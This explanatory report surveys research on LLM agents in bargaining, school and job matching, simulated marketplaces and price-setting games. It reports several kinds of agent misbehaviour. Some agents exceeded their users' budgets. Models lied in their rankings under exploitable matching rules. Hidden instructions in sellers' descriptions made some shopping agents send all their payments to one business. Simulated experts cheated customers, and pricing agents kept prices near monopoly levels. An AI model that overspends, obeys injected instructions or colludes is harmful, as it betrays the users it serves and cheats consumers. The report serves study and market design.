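*The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of simulated consumer purchases by Zhu, Sun and co-authors, estimated that sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. According to Ríos and colleagues, the study also found that some agents exceeded their users' budgets and some reached deadlock even though a mutually profitable price existed. Poorer customers are more likely to rely on cheap agents, so they could be hurt most by unequal bargaining.

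### Trading in groups of three

With more than two parties, one agent's offers also change what the others can do. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game with three players and two, three or four colours of chip. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each other colour. Players take turns proposing swaps, three each, and cannot chat. If both of the other players accept a swap, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade.

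Accepting a profitable offer can be a mistake if it uses up chips needed for a better one. In one game, a player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents. She accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have gained her $2.00, but she had only one red chip left.

In the experiment, 216 people played in groups of three and were paid what they gained. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical agent then played from the same starting positions, each in groups of its own kind. The statistical agent began by treating all possible private values as equally likely, then ruled out those that conflicted with the other players' answers. For example, if a player refused to give up a blue chip for a green one, the agent inferred that blue was worth more than 50 cents to her.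 It then made the offer that maximized its own expected gain.

The statistical agents captured 74% to 80% of the maximum possible gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o captured 62% and people 59%, but they traded very differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Such generosity does a group little harm when everyone is generous. Qian and colleagues never had different kinds of player trade with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o would lose to the statistical agents, whose offers were far more selfish.

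*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, let people decide how much to delegate to AI. Its 243 participants played three games in groups of three, with a different AI tool in each game. An advisor suggested moves that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move, which the player could not veto. Players could decline the help on any turn. All three tools used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts that had outperformed people in simulations, and each group got them in random order.

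| Help available | Group's share of the maximum gain | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

Players liked the AI advisor best, which proposed offers they could edit, but only access to the delegate, which made offers for them, clearly raised their average gain. Players with an advisor sent its proposed offer unchanged 71% of the time, and their edits seem to have removed some of the best offers, which looked lopsided. The delegate tended to offer larger swaps that left more for the player who accepted them.

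People who never used the delegate for an offer also benefited. They each earned 21.8% of the maximum gain, compared with 20.1% for those who did use it and 17.9% for people in groups without AI. Almost half of the overall improvement went to these non-users. The evidence is only suggestive. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.10 for the groups and 0.16 for the non-users. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, and the non-users may have been better players, since people chose whether to delegate.

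### A posted price

A designer can remove most of the bargaining and keep most of the gains from trade. Suppose a buyer's value *v* and a seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A third party fixes the price at 1/2, and each side can only accept or reject it. They trade if both accept.

A truthful answer is safe whatever the other side does. At a price of 0.5, a buyer with a value of 0.7 gains 0.2 by saying "yes" if the seller agrees and nothing otherwise, and a false "no" could only forfeit that gain. Bluffs and anchors can't change the price. If an agent answers wrongly because it misjudges its principal's value, the mistake costs at most the difference between the true value and the price.

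Both sides accept a quarter of the time. In those cases, the average value is 3/4 and the average cost is 1/4, so the average gain is 1/2 and the expected gain is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6, so the posted price captures 75% of the possible gains. It misses trades such as one between a buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.6, because the seller refuses.

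Splitting the difference between sealed offers, as in Erika and Peter's piano sale, can do better. In the linear equilibrium, the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. This captures about 84% of the possible gains, but only if both sides play it. If the buyer offers less, the seller asks for more, or both, by a total of *s*, they trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least *t* = 1/4 + 3*s*/2, and the captured share becomes 1 − 3*t*² + 2*t*³.

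| Rule and behaviour | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| Posted price of 1/2, truthful answers | 75% |
| Sealed offers, equilibrium | 84% |
| Sealed offers, each side 0.05 greedier | 65% |
| Sealed offers, each side 1/12 greedier | 50% |

Sealed offers lose their advantage once the buyer's and seller's prices are only about 0.05 further apart in total than in equilibrium, or $5 for an item worth up to $100. Many departures in the experiments are larger, such as opening prices that hardly depend on the seller's cost. Some errors are towards generosity, which would increase the total gains from trade, but a designer can't count on those once developers train agents for profit.

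The weakness of a posted price is that somebody has to choose it well. A price of *p* captures a fraction 3*p*(1 − *p*) of the possible gains, so a price of 0.8 captures only 48%. The third party who sets it needs a fair idea of what such items are worth and no stake in the result. Finding such a third party is plausible for used phones but much less so for a consultancy contract.

### Free negotiation against central matching

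In markets without prices, the alternative to free negotiation is a central procedure. In their June 2026 matching experiments, Hoshino and colleagues also let the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiate freely. In one form, the software paired applicants and places at random in each round. In the other, applicants chose whom to write to. They could chat or apply formally, for up to 30 rounds.

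Random pairing produced a stable match in at most 60% of runs in any condition, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. When applicants chose their contacts, the rate of stable matches was below 70% in most conditions but reached 99% or 100% in three. Random pairing gave an efficient result at most 46% of the time, compared with at least 99% when applicants picked places in random order. Free negotiation can work, but its success depended heavily on the preferences involved.

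The agents' lead over people in truthfulness depended on the procedure.

| Procedure | LLM agents who ranked truthfully | People who ranked truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants pick in random order | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | about 70% |

The last two rows cover the two sets of preferences in which lying can help an applicant under the adjusted procedure. That procedure improves applicants' results by cancelling temporary claims that only block other people, but it is not strategy-proof. People are more honest under it than under ordinary deferred acceptance, while the models were less honest. The models also lied often under a rule that makes first-round acceptances binding, and those lies frequently won them a better place. Agents may therefore commonly exploit a loophole that few people notice.

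Top trading cycles was the exception to this pattern. It is strategy-proof, yet Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. Suppose student A wants school X but has top priority at school Y, while student B wants Y and has top priority at X. A points to X, X to B, B to Y, and Y back to A. This closes a loop, so A gets X and B gets Y. Y keeps pointing to A until she has a place, so she can rank X first without risking her place at Y. A might still rank Y first if she wrongly fears losing her priority there.

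Averaged over all the procedures, including free negotiation, the job-market wording also led to an efficient match less often, in about 60% of runs compared with 67% for the high-school and nursery versions. Truthful rankings were rarer too, but stability hardly differed. The effect came mainly from GPT-5.2, perhaps because its training text contains more advice about strategy in job applications than in nursery applications. A procedure that passes its tests as a school match may need new tests before anyone uses it to assign jobs.

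### Changing the protocol

The simplest protection is a spending limit that software enforces outside the model. The software checks each deal the agent accepts against the principal's limit and blocks any that would lose money. Instructions in the prompt are weaker, as the limit-breaking deals in Deng's experiment show. The software check can hardly fail if the limit is right, but it only prevents losses. An agent with a limit of $1,000 can still pay $999 for something it could have bought for $500, so the check doesn't solve the problem of unequal agents.

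Structured offers restrict what agents can say to each other. Deng's agents had five permitted messages and Qian's players could not chat, but neither study compared the same agents with and without free text, so the benefit of restricting messages remains unproven. Fixed formats should at least stop agents from inventing costs or appealing to emotion. They won't stop all exploitation, because Miceli-Barone's profit-trained agents exploited others through the prices they named, while their messages stayed bland.

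The advisor condition, where a person approved or edited every move, partly tested confirmation by the principal. Groups did no better than without AI, and the edits seem to have lost them good trades. But the game had no catastrophic errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many serious mistakes a human check would catch. Zhu, Thain and their co-authors suggest a veto window, in which the delegate's move goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, but they did not test one. It might keep more of the delegate's good offers, and a platform could require full confirmation only for large or unusual deals.

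During the negotiation, a mediator could collect both sides' private figures and propose a deal without passing the figures on. This prevents the inflated demands that full disclosure caused in the double auctions. It does not by itself remove the reason to lie, because a mediator that splits the difference between reported limits is in effect running the sealed-offer game. To remove that reason, the mediator would have to use something like the posted price.

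A mediator could influence which agents people choose before a negotiation begins. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that when each side chooses the agent that is best for itself, both may end up worse off. They used average payoffs from existing bargaining data on 13 older models to calculate which pair two self-interested users would pick. Allowing only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash would raise the users' combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving users vouchers when both followed the advice, would raise it by about 30%, at a cost to the platform of about 10% of the original payoff.

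Nobody has tried either scheme in a live market. The first depends on excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash from the list, because with it included, the users could settle on a pair that does worse than no mediation. A platform would have to repeat the calculation whenever a new model appeared, and a platform that sells its own models would have an incentive to recommend them.

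## Simulated marketplaces

The agents in the bargaining experiments already knew whom they would deal with. In a marketplace, an agent first has to find suitable sellers and decide which to contact and when to stop looking. It can make a mistake at each step, and if many agents make the same mistake, sellers can learn to profit from it. Researchers study these problems by filling a simulated market with agents and changing one rule at a time.

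### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that Microsoft released in October 2025. Assistant agents shop on behalf of customers, and service agents sell on behalf of businesses. The agents have five actions. Both kinds can send text messages and check for new ones, only service agents can send order proposals with items and prices, and only assistants can search for businesses and pay for proposals.

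The customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor. Each asked for one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A customer's gain from a purchase was

*V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who gets everything she asked for at $10 gains $12. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, she loses the full $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so it is a narrower measure than total welfare.

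Bansal's team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With ordinary keyword search, all six commercial models still did better than a program that bought from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the other requirements, so asking businesses questions helped.

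Longer lists of search results made the agents' purchases worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal settings. An ideal shopper can't lose from extra options, because she can ignore them. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its results did not improve. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposals they receive are more often bad.

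The assistants also read businesses' descriptions of themselves, and in one test a business's description included fake credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or hidden instructions for the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although the stronger version of the hidden instructions worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two of the open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business that planted the instructions. Fake credentials and reviews also swayed those two open models.

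### The first offer

The most consistent weakness was a preference for the first proposal to arrive. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which usually gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When the list contained three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often.

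Bansal and colleagues call this an advantage for speed "over quality", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. If the three proposals were as alike as the businesses in the list test, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The habit becomes expensive when offers differ. If three restaurants meet a customer's requirements and charge $9, $10 and $12, and the most expensive one answers first, the agent overpays by $3. When agents choose this way, restaurants have more to gain from faster software than from lower prices.

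Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment with models from 2026. *PriceBench* (2026), a September benchmark for agents that book travel, treats the effect as a continuing risk. It measures a model's preferences only after the model passes a check on its sensitivity to order. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), also from September, found a related effect in double auctions. The session's first offer influenced the other side's opening offers, even though the rules did not tie them together. Early offers therefore probably still carry too much weight with some current models, but the 2025 percentages may not hold for the best ones.

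### Collecting offers before choosing

A platform can remove the reward for speed by changing when the assistant sees the proposals.

1. It forwards the customer's request and collects proposals for a fixed period, such as one minute.
2. It shuffles them.
3. It shows them all together, and only then lets the assistant pay.

Any business that replies before the deadline now has the same chance as the fastest one.

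Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made a similar argument about stock exchanges in 2015, and *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to markets with AI traders. Suppose two funds track the same share index and the price of one jumps. For a few milliseconds, the other is still on sale at its old price, and the first trader to reach the exchange gets the bargain. Competition makes the race faster without removing the bargain, so traders keep paying for speed. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and executes them together at a single price. Traders who have all seen the news then have to compete on price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than her rivals benefits only when news arrives in time for her to act before the batch closes but too late for them, which is 1% of the time.

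The two problems have different causes. On a stock exchange, even perfectly rational traders have to race because the exchange handles orders one at a time. In Magentic Marketplace, an assistant could solve the problem by waiting a little before it pays. Batching there makes up for the agents' failure to wait, so a platform might no longer need it once the agents improve.

Shuffling is fair to sellers but doesn't make the agent a better shopper. If GPT-4.1 treated the top of a shuffled list as it treated the first proposal to arrive, each of three businesses would win a third of the time, and the customer would get the best offer only a third of the time. Evidence that models favour the top of a list is mixed. The leading models showed no clear preference for any position in Bansal's test, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a shopping benchmark in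 which Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. For requests as simple as these, ordinary software could remove unsuitable proposals and sort the rest by price.

The platform also has to accept only one proposal per verified business, so that no business can improve its chances by entering under several names. It also has to decide how much the winner is paid. If the cheapest suitable business is paid the price it named, businesses have to guess one another's offers, as in a first-price auction. If it is paid the amount of the second-lowest offer, each business can safely state its true cost.

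No published experiment appears to have tested whether batching would cure the first-offer habit in LLM shopping agents. In a related November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market and adjusted its trading rule together with other features. Their trading rule helped only when slow traders took part, so the value of a rule can depend on how fast the participants are. But most of the results come from 40 stylised markets, and Claude models read the news in only six others. The traders were also not choosing among proposals, so the simulation doesn't show whether batching would work for shopping agents.

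### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

Comparing offers doesn't help a buyer much if she can't judge what she needs. A car owner may not know whether the garage replaced a part that was still good, or charged for a part it never replaced. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word even after the purchase.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 in the roles of four experts and four customers. Each customer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A minor treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, and each customer then chooses an expert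 or stays out of the market and keeps 1.6. They compared three sets of rules.

- **Free market:** the expert can give either treatment and charge for either.
- **Verifiability:** the customer can see which treatment she received, so the expert has to charge the price for that one.
- **Liability:** the expert has to solve the problem but can still charge for a major treatment after giving a minor one.

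In theory, verifiability works through profit margins. If the prices are 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to give the wrong one. Customers should therefore look for equal margins, and competition should lead experts to offer them. Both verifiability and liability should produce a total income of 24 per round, compared with 12 in the free market, where experts always give the minor treatment.

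The experts' instructions also varied. Some experts had no stated objective, while others were told to maximise their own profit, care only about fairness, or maximise the joint payoff of expert and customer. The table shows how many customers bought anything when the market ran for a single round.

| Expert's objective | Free market | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | none | all | all |
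| Own profit | none | none | all |
| Fairness | none | none | all |
| Joint payoff | almost all | all | all |

Liability was the only rule that guaranteed a solved problem whatever the experts' objective, but it did not guarantee a low price. Experts with no stated objective or a profit objective charged about 8 for everything, which left the customer with about 2 and the expert with about 4. In theory, competition should have given the customer 5 and the expert 1.

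Verifiability failed because the customers looked at prices instead of margins. Experts without a stated objective charged about 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, earning 2 and 1 respectively. A customer should therefore have expected the minor treatment every time, for an average gain of 10/2 − 4 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 she could keep by staying out, yet every customer bought. Profit-maximising experts charged about 5 and 9, with equal margins of 3, and nobody bought. Those customers were lucky to stay out, because the experts mostly intended to cheat even though they had nothing to gain from it.

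When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market. The researchers did not repeat the liability condition, but they added versions in which customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds. They compared the results with those of a 2011 experiment that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran with people. The table shows each market's gain over what customers could keep by staying out, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

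| Rule | People | No objective | Own profit | Fairness | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 13% | 47% | 50% | 89% | 87% |
| Free market, known experts | 14% | 78% | 19% | 85% | 85% |
| Verifiability | 34% | 9% | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| Verifiability, known experts | 46% | 50% | 35% | 83% | 84% |

Liability ranks first and solves the problem for both people and agents, but the rest of the ranking differs. Verifiability improves on the free market for people, but it made outcomes much worse for agents with no stated objective or a profit objective, unless profit-maximising experts were recognisable. Letting customers recognise experts helped in some conditions and hurt in others. In a free market with profit-maximising experts, customers earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds when they could recognise the experts and $160 when they could not. They would have earned about $102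 if every customer had stayed out of the market. Customers who could recognise experts kept returning to ones who cheated them because the prices were low.

The experts' objectives mattered more than the rules in the repeated markets, but a platform can't easily control those objectives because it doesn't write the experts' prompts. Experts told to maximise the joint payoff also often lost money, so few businesses would deploy them. Disclosing the objectives might help. The theory in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) predicts that customers who can see that an expert's agent is committed to the joint payoff will behave as they do under liability. The platform would have to guarantee that the agent follows its published objective.

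All these results come from one model, GPT-5.1, under one set of prompts. A newer model might well compare margins if it worked through the sellers' incentives. Until someone tests this, liability is the safer choice because it does not depend on the customer's reasoning. But liability requires a way to verify afterwards whether the seller solved the problem, which is often hard in medicine or law.

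### When platform and sellers exploit the same weakness

A shopping platform decides the order in which buying agents see products, and sellers write the descriptions. In a model published in January 2026, Affonso examines what happens when both learn which choices are profitable. The platform and the sellers never communicate, but both profit from the same agents' biases. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, to distinguish it from price collusion among competing sellers.

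The model has one platform, six sellers and one buying agent. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments, which product gets a badge, and whether to add a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers choose how much to pay and how persuasive to make their descriptions. They all learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso ran the simulation 100 times. The buyer is a formula instead of a language model. It gives each product a score of

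0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

and is more likely to choose products with higher scores. The bonuses represent its biases towards high positions, badges, persuasive text and decoys.

| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | up 9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | down 27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | down 37.1% |

Affonso reports the last result as a joint effect of +37.1%, where a plus sign means harm. This figure is the fall in consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Total welfare, which also includes platform and seller income, fell by 24.6%. The platform gained a little, but the sellers lost 21.5%, so most of what consumers lost did not go to anyone else.

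Persuasion by sellers helped consumers as long as the platform ranked products by quality. In the model, persuasive text works best near the top of the list, so it mainly helped the best products. When the platform sold the top positions, sellers of weaker products could buy that advantage. In another test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' strategies helped consumers when payments counted for up to 67% of the ranking, but cut consumer surplus by 69% when only payments counted. A platform might therefore prevent much of the harm by keeping some weight on quality, although the model doesn't establish how much weight a real platform would need.

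When Affonso set all the biases to zero, the platform and the sellers had nothing to exploit, and the joint effect was −0.5%, a negligible gain for consumers. But without the bonuses those biases add, the agent chooses almost at random, because quality and price together separate the best product's score from the worst by only about 0.05. For the biased agent, the first position alone adds 1.30. Applying the formula to the six products gives the unbiased agent an average consumer surplus of about 0.14, less than the biased agent achieved even when everyone exploited it. The biased agent did well in the fair market because it followed a ranking that put the best products first.

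The size of the harm depends on these assumed numbers, which Affonso based on earlier studies of people and language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. When he set all the biases to the same moderate level, the fall in consumer surplus shrank from 37.1% to 12.3%. Tripling the weight on quality reduced the fall to 15.7%. Consumers lost in both cases, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Even when consumers ignored the agent half of the time and picked the best product themselves, their surplus fell by 15.1%.

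### From a bias to a market

Simulations are good at showing how a bias spreads through a market. If agents prefer the first reply, businesses have a reason to invest in speed, and if agents prefer the top of a list, the platform can sell that position. Erlei and Meub's customers mostly chose the lowest price, so each expert with any customers served about three of them, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. An experimenter who watches an agent make isolated choices would not see these effects. Reusens and colleagues list how agents' errors distort whole markets as an open question in their field, and note early evidence that AI agents concentrate demand on a few products.

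A simulation can't show how often this happens in real markets. Its designers decide how many businesses can serve a customer, how much their prices differ and which model everyone uses, so welfare losses of 44% or 37.1% apply only to the simulated markets. GPT-4o may take the first offer every time in a simulation, but a real customer loses nothing from that if only one restaurant can deliver to her.

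Even a rule's measured effect within a simulation can be an artefact. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which small Qwen2.5 models played both buyers and sellers. Two platform rules, one against prying into buyers' budgets and one against forcing extras on them, seemed to raise welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 points for the three model sizes. But the sellers under these rules had also used a different offer format, which let buyers decline individual extras. When all sellers used the same format, the effects were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8 points.

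Chance was another problem. The four largest gains with the biggest model averaged 229 points. When Zhu and Chang repeated those cases three times, the average was only 37.6, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some other simulations reduce this noise by reusing the same market. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then copies the saved market and continues it for a week with a different model controlling 20 of the agents. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of freight markets, uses the same carriers and loads in some of its conditions so that it can compare those conditions in pairs.

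A simulated seller may also fail to act out its assigned role. In a small test by Zhu and Chang, sellers told to push hard for profit earned an average of 33.8 points, while those simply told to be self-interested earned 57.5. The researchers then replaced the language model with fixed programs. Against a seller that maximised profit perfectly, the two rules lowered total welfare by 24.5 points, because such a seller already offered the most valuable package and charged as much as it could. Against a seller that forced worthless extras on buyers, the same rules raised welfare by 18.7 points. Buyers gained 44.0 points in both cases, so a platform that measured only their gains could not have told the two markets apart.

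## Experiments on collusion and correlated behaviour

In Affonso's simulation, a platform and its sellers learned to exploit the same buyer. Agents on the same side of a market can also fail together. Rival sellers may keep prices high, or rival bidders may keep bids low, without being told to. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. These two problems can produce similar prices, but they require different remedies.

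### Two sellers and 300 rounds

Most research on high prices builds on a game that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran with GPT-4. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges *p*₁ while its rival charges *p*₂ sells

100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

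units. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.60 | 1.92 | 41 | 17 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly benchmark. That price is hard for separate owners to sustain because either firm can earn more by undercutting the other.

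Each agent received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It did not have the demand formula and could not communicate with its rival. The instructions set the goal of maximizing long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version of the instructions added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

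Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder about sales, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. With the reminder about profitability, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, the agents with the profitability reminder also said in all 20 trials that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed how they used that knowledge.

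Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while notes in favour of undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore explains part of the high prices, but the agents did little to punish a rival that cut its price. With the profitability reminder, a price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the rival in the next round. If that pattern also held for large cuts, a firm that lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.60 would still earn about 38 per round after its rival had fully adjusted. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because neither agent tried such a cut for long.

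The same team had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions. Both valued the item at *v*, so competition should have pushed both bids up to *v*. The experiment compared two prompts that differed only in which true reminder they contained. When reminded that higher bids win more often, the agents bid close to *v* and each earned 0.6% of *v* per round. When reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned 11.5%. The seller's average revenue was therefore about 99% of *v* with the first reminder and 77% with the second.

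Fish and colleagues call such results collusion, using the word broadly to include high prices that learning programs reach without people designing them to. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and these agents had none.

### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish's team repeated the pricing game with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the profitability reminder. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

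*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four cheap models in September 2026 at their lowest reasoning setting. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The profit column gives average profit on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%).

| Four copies of | Average price | Profit | Runs with a stable price |
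|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

The original result clearly holds for Claude and Gemini. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price. GPT-5 nano's prices mostly drifted so high that customers left, which hurt both the firms and their customers. *Collusion* is a poor word for this outcome, since the firms would have earned more by competing.

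*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a similar mix for GPT-6 Luna. In three of five two-firm markets, prices settled in a range from the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. In the other two, they stayed above the monopoly level. When the researchers replaced a firm with a new agent, that agent set its first price near the highest it had been told it could charge, so replacing agents did not restore competition.

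*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. *Sticky Collusion* used the same market with GPT-6 Luna, including the chat and a chief executive who pressed for higher margins, but only one session traded clearly above the competitive price of $90, at $97.13. The others traded between $86.68 and $90.50. In every session, all five sellers asked the same price as one another each hour, so identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion.

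Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for conditions that break up high prices. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 told to care about long-run profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. When one was told to care only about immediate profit, the markup fell to 10%, and when both were, it fell to about zero. In Fish's experiment, by contrast, telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is preferable to later profit left the average price at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Keppo's team gave its agents definite time horizons, which may have been easier to act on than a general preference.

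Adding competitors lowered prices in Keppo's experiments, but only once there were more than three sellers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's four Claude agents reached 79% of the possible extra profit, so a designer can't assume that four sellers are enough for every model.

### Choosing alike

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how similar models' choices are. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other things. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were promised a reward for matching a partner's answer, and some were promised a reward for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

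| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentive to differ, but not enough. Two agents that choose at random among *n* answers match with probability 1/*n*, so a 27% match rate corresponds to choosing among fewer than four answers, though the models knew many more. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time.

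Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models did better on average. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, produced no statistically significant improvement, and giving each copy the profile of a different person did not close the gap with people. The data date from November 2025, and naming cities is very different from bidding, but the same difficulty could arise whenever agents do better by making different choices, for example when choosing among suppliers with limited stock.

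A market can partly correct correlated behaviour. In the freight simulation in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the agents' choices were extremely alike on the first day. Whether they stayed alike depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. If a popular carrier becomes more expensive as it fills up, agents have a reason to choose another one, even if they all think alike.

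Who is harmed by a bidding error depends on whether other bidders make the same error. In the earlier auction experiments, GPT-4o bid about 88% of its value under the second-price rule. Suppose two bidders with values of 30 and 28 both use such an agent. They bid 26.4 and 24.6, so the bidder with the higher value still wins but pays 24.6 instead of 28, and only the seller is worse off. If only the higher-value bidder uses the agent, her bid of 26.4 loses to a truthful bid of 28, which hurts her and lowers welfare.

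A seller who sees only the low price can't tell whether the agents are colluding or share a habit of bidding too little. Testing the agents in a single auction with no past or future rounds would help distinguish them. The habit would remain, while low bids that depend on the rival's earlier behaviour should disappear.

### Why simple auctions are easy to rig

A bidder ring is a group of bidders that agree not to compete. If the strongest member of a ring bids its value in a second-price auction and the others stay out, no member gains by breaking the agreement, as the example of a two-bidder cartel showed. The ring therefore does not need payments or threats to enforce it. The same is true in a clock auction, where a member that broke the agreement would have to stay in longer than the strongest member to win.

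In a first-price auction, the ring's chosen member has to bid low, and even paying the other members may not stop them from outbidding it. Suppose three members value an item at 30, 28 and 20, know each other's values and face no outside bidders. If the first bids 1, the second can bid 2 and gain 26, and the third can bid 2 and gain 18. To prevent this, the first member would have to promise them at least 44 in total, but it gains only 29 from winning. A higher bid reduces the payments needed but also leaves less to share. Whatever it bids, the first member can keep at most 2, which is what it would earn by competing and paying 28.

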